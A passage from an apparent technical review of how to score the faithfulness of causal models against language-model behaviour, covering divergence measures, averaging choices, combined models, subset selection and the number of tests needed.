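Perfect accuracy also doesn't guarantee a high JSS. If the network always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the causal model always assigns it 0.51, with the remainder on one other token, then IIA is 1 but the mean JSS is only 0.73. JSS is also more lenient than it looks, since a uniform guess of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.85 against the network in the first example.

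### Causal models that predict a single answer

The position model and the word model each output one name. To compare either model with a next-token distribution, a researcher can convert its output to a one-hot prediction, which gives that name a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Suppose one causal model makes a one-hot prediction of "Ann", a second gives "Ann" 0.6 and "Pete" 0.4 as before, and the network still gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

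| Measure | Causal model (0.6, 0.4) | Causal model (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| KL, network to causal model | 0.33 bits | Infinite |
| KL, causal model to network | 0.45 bits | 0.15 bits |
| JSS | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The one-hot model scores better on total variation, JSS and one direction of KL, but infinitely worse on the other direction, because it gives zero probability to "Pete", which the network would produce one time in ten. Against a real language model, the KL divergence in that direction is infinite on every run, because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The mean over the dataset would then be infinite too, however good the causal model's answers were.

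The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves a little probability from the predicted answer to the alternatives. But the amount moved can determine which model scores better. If the one-hot model gives "Pete" a probability of 0.01, its KL divergence from the network's distribution falls to 0.21 bits, which is lower than the other model's. If it gives "Pete" 0.001, the divergence is 0.53 bits, which is higher than the other model's. At one in a million, it is 1.52 bits. The proposed mechanism is the same in all three cases, so a KL divergence for a smoothed prediction is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the amount of smoothing. A researcher could instead estimate the amount from separate data, but it then becomes a fitted parameter of the causal model, and a rival model should be given the same kind of parameter.

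Gur-Arieh and colleagues report KL divergences in both directions alongside JSS, and their ranking of some causal models also depends on the measure. Their KL values are finite even for one-hot predictions, so the zeros must have been replaced, but they don't mention smoothing when they describe the evaluation. JSS can handle zeros without smoothing. For a one-hot prediction, it depends only on the probability the network gives the predicted token, not on how the network divides the rest among other tokens.

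### The whole vocabulary or a few candidates

A causal model of binding may have nothing to say about most of the vocabulary. It predicts which name the network will retrieve, but not whether the network will first write "The answer is". Researchers therefore often restrict the comparison to a set $C$ of candidate answers and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$p^C_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in C}p_j}\qquad\text{for } i \text{ in } C.$$

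Applying the softmax to the candidates' logits alone has the same effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this with the 20 possible answers in their lists.

Rescaling hides any probability that the network puts on tokens outside the candidate set. Suppose the network gives "Ann" 0.45, "Pete" 0.05 and "The" 0.50. Over the two names alone, its distribution becomes (0.9, 0.1), and a causal model that predicts the same distribution gets a perfect JSS of 1. Over all three tokens, that causal model has a JSS of 0.69 and a total variation of 0.50, because it gives "The" no probability. This could matter a good deal after an intervention. If a swap damages the network so badly that it mostly produces irrelevant words, the little probability left on the candidates may still match the causal model's prediction once it is rescaled.

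However, a comparison over the whole vocabulary can hide a disagreement about the answer. Suppose both distributions give "The" a probability of 0.98, but the network gives "Ann" 0.018 and "Pete" 0.002, while the causal model gives "Ann" 0.002 and "Pete" 0.018. Their JSS is 0.99 over the whole vocabulary but 0.47 over the two names. The second number is more useful for studying how the network retrieves names.

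Both choices are valid, but they measure different things. A score over candidates describes how the network chooses among them, given that it chooses one. Anyone who reports such a score should also report the candidates' total probability after the intervention. If that total is close to 1 on every run, rescaling hides very little. A compromise is to keep the candidates' original probabilities and combine all other tokens into a single "other" category. Combining tokens cannot lower the JSS, so this version may still give the causal model too high a score, but it counts probability that moves to tokens outside the candidate set.

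### Advice from studies of activation patching

Most published advice on these measures comes from studies that use activation patching to find the components that matter for a task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the probability of the correct answer, the logit difference and the KL divergence. They altered sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple so that GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name. They then restored one attention head at a time to its value from the unaltered sentence and measured how far the output moved back towards the original output.

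Earlier work had found two attention heads in this network that lower its performance on the task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, they missed one of the two. The altered sentence had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold. The logit difference and the KL divergence detected both heads. They also tried replacing every name with an unrelated one, which reduced the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, but the logit difference could still detect them.

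They generally advise against using probability and prefer the logit difference, because it cancels out components that raise the logits of all names equally, such as a head that only detects that a name should come next. They also consider the KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, since it covers the whole output distribution.

*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide that Nanda co-wrote, gives a further reason to prefer logits. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily raise a logit by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.73, or from 0.001 to 0.007. The guide also warns of a flaw in the logit difference. If the altered sentence makes the network rate the wrong name as more likely than the right one, any swap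 that damages the network and flattens its output will shrink that difference, so it will appear to restore the right answer. The guide recommends calculating several measures, which takes little extra computation once the network has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they conflict.

A circuit can recover more than 100% of the logit difference if it leaves out components that lower performance, whereas the KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's distribution in either direction. According to the guide, however, the KL divergence also responds to differences unrelated to the task.

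No single measure has become standard in later work. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference between the original and altered text the "canonical" statistic for circuits like the one Zhang and Nanda studied, while *MechRL* uses KL. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mention both as ways to measure faithfulness. The choice may matter less when the differences between circuits are large. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extracted many circuits for three tasks from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured how often each circuit's output differed from the full network's and the KL divergence between the two. These measures were highly correlated in all their experiments, but a high correlation across many circuits does not guarantee that the measures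 agree about any particular pair.

This advice only partly carries over to causal models. Patching studies measure how much a component matters, and that effect can be any size. Because a faithfulness score measures whether the network did what the causal model predicted, an effect that is too large is also an error. The logit difference is still useful if we compare its value in the two models, but the gap between those values is infinite when the causal model's prediction is one-hot.

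### Which measure suits which claim

Top-token agreement directly tests the claim that a causal model predicts the network's answer, if the network always outputs its most probable token. It is also the natural choice for causal models that output a single answer, because it doesn't require inventing probabilities for them. It is a poor choice if the network's top tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, since tiny errors then determine whether the two models agree.

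For a claim about one contrast, such as whether a stored clause number makes the network give "Pete" a higher probability than "Ann", the researcher should measure the logit difference between the two names. The researcher should also check both probabilities, in case both names have become very unlikely.

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret for claims about how often the network will sample each answer, because it bounds the error in the probability of any set of answers. JSS is reasonable for ranking several causal models on a bounded scale, especially if some of them make one-hot predictions. But JSS values near 1 are hard to interpret alone, so it helps to report top-token agreement as well.

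KL from the network to the causal model is the strictest test of a claim that the network will not produce some output. Suppose a causal model assigns a harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and the network assigns it one in a hundred. This error would have little effect on total variation or JSS. It would add about 0.12 bits to the KL divergence, and more if the causal model were even more confident that the answer was impossible. KL in the opposite direction is appropriate when the concern is that the causal model predicts answers the network would never give.

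## Averaging over a dataset

A dataset of a thousand swaps gives a thousand comparisons between the network and the causal model, and papers usually report only their mean. The mean depends on the stage at which the researcher averages, and very different patterns of success and failure can produce the same mean.

### Average first or compare first

Mean JSS compares the two models on each run and then averages the scores. A researcher could instead average each model's distributions over all runs and compare the two averages once. Averaging the distributions first never gives a lower score and may give a much higher one.

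Suppose a network answers "Ann" with certainty on half the inputs and "Pete" with certainty on the other half, while the causal model always gives each name a probability of 0.5. Both average distributions are (0.5, 0.5), so averaging before comparing gives a JSS of 1.00. But on any single input, the network's distribution is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its JSD from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.31, so comparing input by input gives a JSS of 0.69. The causal model has the right overall frequencies, but it has no variable that determines which name the network gives on each input.

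The general rule follows from the log sum inequality. For nonnegative numbers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and $b_1,\dots,b_N$,

$$\sum_k a_k\log_2\frac{a_k}{b_k}\ \ge\ \Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)\log_2\frac{\sum_k a_k}{\sum_k b_k}.$$

Pick one token. Let $a_k$ be its probability under a distribution $p_k$ on run $k$, divided by the number of runs $N$, and let $b_k$ be the same for a second distribution $r_k$. The left side is then the token's average contribution to the KL divergence, and the right side is its contribution to the KL divergence between the average distributions. Adding up over all tokens gives

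$$D(\bar p\,\|\,\bar r)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_k D(p_k\,\|\,r_k),$$

where a bar means an average over runs. This property is called joint convexity. The JSD has it too, because it is half the sum of two KL divergences, each measured to the midpoint $m_k=(p_k+q_k)/2$, and the average of the midpoints is the midpoint of the averages. Subtracting from 1 reverses the inequality:

$$\mathrm{JSS}(\bar p,\bar q)\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_k \mathrm{JSS}(p_k,q_k).$$

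Intuitively, someone who sees a token and its input can tell the two models apart at least as well as someone who sees only the token. The two ways of averaging can differ by the full range of the score. In the earlier example of two models that give "Ann" and "Pete" on opposite inputs, averaging the distributions before comparing them gives a JSS of 1, while comparing them on each input first gives 0.

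Averaging within groups of inputs gives a score between these extremes. For example, a researcher might average separately over texts with the queried food in the first clause and texts with it in the second, compare the two models within each group, and then take the mean weighted by group size. Splitting a group further can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The "mean JSS" reported in two papers may therefore come from tests of different strictness. This matters for the entity-binding study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, discussed later.

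Total variation and both directions of KL follow the same rule, so averaging the distributions first never makes the two models look further apart. It can, however, lower top-token agreement. Suppose the network gives "Ann" 0.9 on one run and 0.4 on another, the causal model gives "Ann" 0.6 and 0.1, and "Pete" gets the rest each time. The top tokens match on both runs, but the network's average for "Ann" is 0.65 and the causal model's is 0.35, so the top tokens differ after averaging.

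Averaging first is sometimes useful. A network may give "Ann" a slightly higher probability than "Pete" whatever the question, and a causal model of binding isn't meant to explain that bias. Averaging over many names cancels it out. But averaging can also cancel out the causal model's errors about which entity the network retrieves, so a researcher who averages first should also report the run-by-run score.

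### Failures that a mean hides

A mean JSS of 0.95 could come from a JSS of 0.95 on every run, or from perfect agreement on 95% of runs and no overlap on the rest. A confidence interval for the mean shows how precise that estimate is, not how low the JSS is on the worst runs.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which the outputs of three published circuits differed most from the full network's. The first circuit, in GPT-2 small, picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. The second, in the same network, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a small four-layer transformer, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

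They replaced all contributions from outside the circuit with values from a second text, and measured the KL divergence from the full network's output to the circuit's. In the harsher version, the second text could be any text of the right form. In the milder version, it had to match the first as it had in the earlier studies. For the names circuit, both texts had the same place and the same object. Each version used a million pairs of texts per circuit.

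| Circuit | Replacement texts | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Names | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Years | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Years | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

With matched texts, the names circuit's largest divergence is 15 times its mean and about 15 standard deviations above it. The sentences that produce such large divergences look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full network predicts "Stephen" as the next word, while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob", which would mean that Jacob gave the necklace to himself.

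The harsher test may not be fair, because nobody had found or tested these circuits under such conditions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by noting that, in the published explanation of the names circuit, the place and the object play no part in choosing the name. If that is right, replacing them should do little harm. The harsher test raises the mean as well as the maximum, so an average would already have revealed much of that problem. The matched results are therefore better evidence that a mean can hide failures.

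The worst cases can also suggest what an explanation has left out. In the harsher test of the names circuit, six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the other four cases, including the very worst, involve a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects. The pattern is clearer for the parameters circuit. In seven of its ten worst cases, the replacements came from the same text, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" although the original function had no such parameter. The years circuit did much better, with the same most likely completion as the full network even in its ten worst cases under the harsher test.

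A sample can bound a high percentile of the divergence, but not its maximum. For example, the sample's 96th percentile can serve as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough for this bound to hold with a probability of 95%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and a probability of 99.9% takes 31,236 samples. The researchers' main experiment uses a million pairs made from 1,000 original and 1,000 replacement texts, but they count it as 1,000 samples for this purpose because the pairs are not independent.

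A researcher could rank interchange interventions by JSS in just the same way, and read through the worst ones before trusting the mean.

### What a score of 70% leaves open

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a causal model is mostly right or could be completely misleading if 70% of swaps have the predicted effect. IIA alone can't answer this, and two imaginary cases show why. Each has 1,000 inputs and an IIA of 70%. For simplicity, a swap between two inputs either works in both directions or fails in both.

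In the first case, the causal model is right about 837 inputs and wrong about the other 163. A swap works only when both inputs are among the 837, so the share of successful swaps is 0.837², or 70%. This causal model accurately describes most inputs, and the researcher can then ask how the rest differ.

In the second case, each pair of inputs has a 30% chance of failing, regardless of what the inputs are, so there is almost certainly no group of more than 30 inputs within which every swap works. The causal model may still be a rough approximation.

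To tell such cases apart, we need to know which pairs of inputs fail, as well as how many.

### Combining causal models

Pîslar and colleagues suspected that a network may use different intermediate quantities on different inputs. They trained a network to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and found that causal models that stored one number or the sum of two were only partly accurate in the middle layers. They took this as a sign that the network moves from one stage to the next at different layers for different inputs.

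Their solution is a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into subsets and uses a different causal model on each. In one of their illustrations, the division depends on the size of $x$:

| Inputs | Stored value $P$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x\le 3$ | $x+y$ | $P+z$ |
| $3<x\le 6$ | $y+z$ | $x+P$ |
| $x>6$ | $x+y+z$ | $P$ |

Each row has its own variable, and the other two are empty. The output is the correct sum in every row, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish this causal model from any of its parts.

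The division needn't follow a neat rule like this one. To find it, Pîslar and colleagues first build an evaluation graph for each causal model. The graph has one node per input, and the edge between two nodes records how swaps between those inputs turned out. Take the causal model that stores $x+y$, and the inputs (4, 2, 8) and (3, 9, 7). The stored values are 6 and 12. Moving the 12 into the first input should give 12 + 8 = 20, and moving the 6 into the second should give 6 + 7 = 13. The edge has a weight of 1 if the network gives both of these answers, 0.5 if it gives only one, and 0 if it gives neither. Within any set $V$ of inputs, the IIA is the average weight over all pairs:

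$$\mathrm{IIA}(V)=\frac{2\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq V}w_{ij}}{|V|\,(|V|-1)}.$$

A greedy algorithm then divides up the inputs:

1. The researcher chooses a minimum faithfulness $\lambda$, such as 0.95.
2. For each causal model, the algorithm ranks the unassigned inputs by how well they are connected in its graph. It adds them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above $\lambda$.
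3. It assigns the largest of these groups to the corresponding causal model and removes those inputs from consideration.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no causal model can take any more inputs.

The leftover inputs go to the trivial model, which is the one in the last row of the table. It stores the full sum and makes no claim about how the network computes it. The share of inputs that go to the other causal models is the combined model's strength:

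$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

In the table above, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have $x>6$, so the strength is 0.6. The algorithm may not find the strongest division, because it never reassigns an input.

Raising $\lambda$ excludes inputs on which swaps fail, so the explanation becomes more faithful but weaker, because it covers fewer inputs. The aim of combining causal models is to cover more inputs at the same faithfulness.

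This worked in both tasks that Pîslar and colleagues tried. At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of causal models covered more inputs than their component models when $\lambda$ was between 0.9 and 1. For example, a combination of the models that store $z$ and $y+z$ covered more inputs than either one alone, and a combination of all the candidates covered the most. The advantage disappeared when $\lambda$ was 0.8.

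The second task was Boolean logic. The inputs were expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)", with truth values for X and Y, a choice of "and" or "or", and three places that could each contain "not" or nothing, which makes 64 inputs. In one comparison at layer 10, no single causal model was perfectly faithful on more than half the inputs. Combining two of them raised this to 75%, or 48 inputs. One of the two stored the truth value of X after applying any "not" directly in front of it, and the other stored either X or the "not".

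Another combination covered 56 of the 64 inputs (88%), though each of its two parts covered less than half alone. One part stored whether there was a "not" in front of X. The other stored X after applying both that "not" and the one outside the brackets, as if "not (A and B)" had first been rewritten as "(not A) or (not B)". With $\lambda$ at 0.8, every causal model covered all 64 inputs, whether or not it was a combination. That level is less demanding than it sounds, because the task has only two answers and random guessing would agree with the causal model half the time.

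Combined models make fewer predictions than their strength suggests. Suppose the original input is (2, 5, 4) and the counterfactual input is (5, 1, 1). In the table above, the combined model uses $x+y$ for the original input, but that variable is empty for the counterfactual input, so the model makes no meaningful prediction for the swap. Pîslar and colleagues therefore calculate faithfulness only over pairs within the same subset. This excludes about half of all pairs if a combined model divides the inputs into two equal subsets, and about 90% if it divides them into ten.

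### Why the trivial model scores perfectly

After a swap, the trivial model always predicts that the network will give the counterfactual input's answer. The network is bound to do so if the researcher swaps every activation after some layer, because the later layers then receive nothing from the original input. Any network that adds correctly would therefore pass, whether it adds from left to right, adds from right to left or looks up each answer in a table.

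Pîslar and colleagues swapped less than that, changing only 256 of the several thousand dimensions that the residual stream has across all the tokens. The trivial model's perfect IIA at every layer therefore shows that those 256 dimensions carry everything about the input that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the network adds.

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a faithfulness of 1 and a strength of 0, so reporting strength stops a researcher from improving a score by making the explanation empty. But strength is a crude safeguard because it treats all the other causal models as equally informative. A causal model that stores only $x$ scores well in the early layers, where this shows only that the first number is still there. An input assigned to this model adds as much to the strength as one assigned to the causal model that stores $x+y$. Interpreting a strength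 of 75% therefore requires knowing which causal models the inputs were assigned to.

### Subsets on which every swap works

Combined models, which divide up all the inputs, grew out of an older method that looks for the largest subset on which a single causal model is exactly right. The 2020 study of "dance" and "move" used the older method to find its groups of up to 98 examples.

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a harder task with sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The network had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and connected two examples if the causal model correctly predicted the network's output for the swaps in both directions. They then searched for the largest clique,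 a group in which every example is connected to every other, so the causal model is correct for every swap within it.

They also required at least one swap in the clique to change the predicted answer, for a reason given in the 2020 study. If all the examples in a clique have the same value for the causal model's variable, every swap replaces that value with itself. The causal model then predicts that the answer will stay the same, which is also what happens if the network ignores the vector. Such a clique can be large and perfectly consistent without providing any evidence that the network uses the variable.

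For almost all the variables tested, a version of BERT that was 88% accurate on the task had cliques that covered a significant share of the examples. The cliques were much smaller in a simpler network that was 46% accurate.

Requiring every pair of inputs in a clique to succeed makes the clique's size very sensitive to noise. Suppose the causal model is essentially right about all 1,000 inputs, but 1% of pairs fail at random. The largest clique would then contain at most about 360 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues criticise the method for this strictness, and their threshold $\lambda$ is one way to relax the requirement.

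Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relax it differently. They call a group a bucket if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. As in the 2021 work, they keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. After finding the buckets, they look for what the inputs in each bucket have in common and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs in.

In their first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C were simple comparisons between letters or other tokens in the input. They deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable was the final answer. At one place in layer 7, this model had an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs split into two buckets, depending on whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a place that stores only C appears to store the answer. The split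 pointed to "A and B" as a missing variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable revealed A. They concluded that the network uses "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

However, the score within one of these buckets means little. When "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so no swap within that bucket can change the predicted answer. The procedure that Li and colleagues describe omits the earlier requirement that at least one swap change the predicted answer. The evidence for their conclusion is instead the contrast between success within the buckets and failure across them, along with the later searches for each variable.

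The same problem is more serious in their experiment on factual recall. They trained an alignment to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, without affecting other facts such as its country or continent. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. Two groups had IIAs of around 98%, one mostly of English-speaking cities and one mostly of Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a set of activations that had no effect on the answer would also pass this test. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the alignment captures even English and Spanish, although Li and colleagues say that it preserves some structure within each language and fails across languages.

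Their experiment on binding is more convincing. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, lists of ten sentences about people filling containers with liquids and asked it questions such as who filled the cup. They tested a version of the position model, in which the network stores the number of the sentence it needs. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while the rest were mostly about the middle of the list. Swaps between those four positions change the predicted answer, so the position model's success there is not trivial. If all ten positions were equally common, the position model would cover about 40% of the inputs.

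### Choosing subsets after seeing the results

In all of these methods, the researcher picks inputs after seeing which swaps work, so the explanation fits the data partly because the researcher chose data that fit it. Finding a fit this way is easier with more candidate causal models and more subsets. At the extreme, a combined model could put every input in its own subset, and then there would be no swaps that could fail.

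Pîslar and colleagues have little protection against this, because they measure strength on the same inputs they used to divide up the dataset. The Boolean task has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, and they trained each alignment on 4,096 examples, so most of the pairs in the evaluation graph had probably appeared in training. A subset that is just a list of 48 expressions is also hard to regard as an explanation, because it implies nothing about new inputs, unlike a rule such as "the network adds $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3".

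In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues responded to the worry by estimating what chance would produce. They imagined a graph with the same 2,678 examples in which each pair was connected with a probability of one half. The expected number of cliques with $k$ members in such a graph is

$$\binom{2678}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which is below $10^{-8}$ for every $k$ above 20. Their largest clique had 98 members. This rules out pure luck, but it isn't a demanding baseline, because real swaps are not independent coin flips. All swaps from the same counterfactual input use the same vector, and a vector that the network ignores could produce an enormous clique of examples with the same predicted answer. They did check that many swaps in each of their groups changed the answer.

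They also point out that the 98 examples contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "pugs", as opposed to "dogs"), which suggests that the method had found a coherent region of meaning rather than a random collection. In the 2021 comparison between networks, the researchers had the same freedom to select examples in both networks but found much smaller subsets in the one that did poorly on the task, so selection alone doesn't guarantee a large subset.

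The best reply so far is to predict which subset a new input belongs to. For the binding task, Li and colleagues trained one classifier that used only the position of the queried sentence. It put an input in the good bucket if the query was about one of the first three sentences or the last one. Among unseen inputs in this bucket, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs worked in both directions. A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the language model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. Among the inputs it put in the good bucket, the IIA was 98%, and 97% of pairs worked in both directions.

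These results show that the good bucket isn't an accident of the prompts in the first sample. The position rule scores lower than the second classifier but is the more useful explanation, because a person can state it and check it on longer lists. The second classifier may predict where the position model works without giving us a reason. Both tests used new prompts from the same template, so they don't show whether the boundary would be in the same place for other kinds of text.

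In a stricter test, the researcher would choose the subsets using half of the inputs, write down the rule that defines them, and apply that rule to the other half. The researcher could then report the faithfulness within each subset, the share of inputs covered, and how often the swaps were supposed to change the answer. Subsets should be chosen for a rival model with the same freedom, since a combined model may beat an uncombined rival because of its extra flexibility.

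## Choosing the inputs and interventions to test

The same causal model can score well on one set of tests and badly on another. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a particular population of inputs and interventions, and it is reliable only if enough of them are tested.

### The population behind a score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the quantity that a score estimates as

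$$F=1-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\,I\sim\Pi}\big[Z(X,I)\big].$$

Here $X$ is an input from the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from the intervention distribution $\Pi$, and $Z$ is the disagreement between the two models on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the earlier formula for $F$, with separate rules for choosing inputs and interventions. More tests give a better estimate of $F$, but $F$ still applies only to inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and interventions drawn from $\Pi$.

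The choice of $\Pi$ can change the IIA even for a network that ignores the swapped vector. Suppose we test the position model on texts with two clauses and pick counterfactual inputs at random. Half of them will have the same clause number as the original input, and for these the position model correctly predicts that the output won't change, so the IIA is 0.5. If we only use counterfactual inputs with a different clause number, the position model always predicts a change, and the IIA is 0.

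Asiaee's main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and Asiaee built simplified versions with fewer. These are compressed networks, not causal models with readable variables, but they can take the same kind of test. Each test uses two images. Every remaining unit has a probability $p$ of taking its value from the second image, in the original and the simplified network alike, and the test checks whether both networks then name the same digit. The scores for versions with 256 units were:

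| How the simplified network was made | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned linear maps (a "soft intervention") | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The merged network scores almost perfectly when a tenth of its units are swapped and poorly when half are. Both scores are correct, but they apply to different populations of interventions. The fraction swapped can also change how methods compare. With 128 units, merging beats removing the least variable units by 0.956 to 0.917 at $p=0.1$, but at $p=0.5$ the scores are 0.483 and 0.493, too close to tell which method is better.

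The choice of similarity measure also matters more under the harsher test. In a further experiment, three measures gave similar scores, between 0.94 and 0.99, when $p$ was at most 0.2. At $p=0.5$, exact agreement gave 0.674 and a version of the KL divergence capped at 1 gave 0.578. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe.

### How many tests a score needs

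If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and samples them independently, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. Solving for $n$ gives $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 tests. A thousand tests give a half-width of 0.043, and a hundred give 0.14.

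These figures are conservative because the inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, however much they vary. For an IIA of 0.95 from a thousand tests, the normal approximation gives a half-width of about 0.014. But both calculations assume the tests are independent, which they aren't when swaps reuse the same texts.

Researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks convincing. Every look is another chance to be misled, and the interval above doesn't allow for that. A confidence sequence does. It gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The simplest construction divides the permitted error among the possible sample sizes, using

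$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

in place of $\delta$ after $n$ tests. These amounts add up to $\delta$. The freedom to stop at any time is expensive: after 5,000 tests the half-width is 0.046 instead of 0.019, and reaching 0.01 takes about 139,000 tests instead of 18,445.

Asiaee also uses a method based on betting, which needs fewer tests. For each possible value of the true score, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether the next result will be above or below it, at odds that are fair if the value is correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The method therefore rules out any value against which the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. It rules out wrong values quickly when the results vary little. Showing that the merged 256-unit network scored at least 0.95 at $p=0.1$ took 342 tests, compared with 9,849 for the simpler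 sequence. Asiaee reports that the betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests across the experiments. Asiaee also simulated 500 evaluations that checked the interval every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of them.

### Searching for failures and choosing the best candidate

A researcher who notices a few failures may want to test more interventions like the ones that failed. Doing so makes the plain average understate faithfulness, but importance weighting can correct it. Each result gets a weight equal to the intervention's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the sampling rule actually used.

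Suppose that 10% of swaps under $\Pi$ are of a rare kind that fails half the time, and the other 90% never fail. The true score is 0.95. If half of the tests use rare swaps, a quarter of all tests fail and the unweighted average is 0.75. Each rare swap has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which gives the correct score of 0.95.

Very large weights would make the estimate unstable, so Asiaee always draws a fixed share of the tests from $\Pi$ itself. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

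In the MNIST experiments, searching for failures did not reduce the number of tests needed. Ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a score of about 0.55 was below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. To show that a score of about 0.92 was above 0.90, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the adaptive sampler took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs, and in the first case failures were common enough to find without a search. The adaptive sampler may be more useful for collecting examples of rare failures than for estimating an average.

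Picking the best of many candidates biases its score upwards. Suppose a researcher tries 100 places in a network, each with a true IIA of 0.70, and runs 100 swaps at each. The highest-scoring place will score around 0.81 by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted probability of error among the candidates. With 100 candidates, estimating each score to within 0.01 then takes about 41,500 swaps per candidate. Choosing the winner on one batch of inputs and scoring it on a new batch usually takes fewer swaps.

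### A precise score that barely separates the candidates

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Each test ran the network on an altered sentence and restored the circuit's heads to their values from the original. The score was the share of the lost logit difference that this restored, clipped to between 0 and 1.

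The 3-head circuit scored 0.964, a 7-head circuit 0.959 and the largest, a 13-head circuit, 0.972. After 2,000 tests the betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.005, so the estimates are precise, but the scores for 3 heads and 13 heads barely differ. The three heads are "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Earlier heads have probably already determined which name to copy, so restoring the name movers restores the answer regardless of how the earlier heads determined it. More tests would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what the other ten heads do.

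Asiaee draws the same distinction in general terms, between estimating a quantity reliably from a finite number of tests and identifying whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. The statistical method addresses only the first problem.

### How the scores of published circuits change with the test

Research on circuits shows how much apparently minor decisions can matter. In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six choices in the design of an ablation experiment:

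- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only where one other component reads it
- whether the replacement is zero, noise, an average or a value from another text
- whether to replace activations at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
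- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

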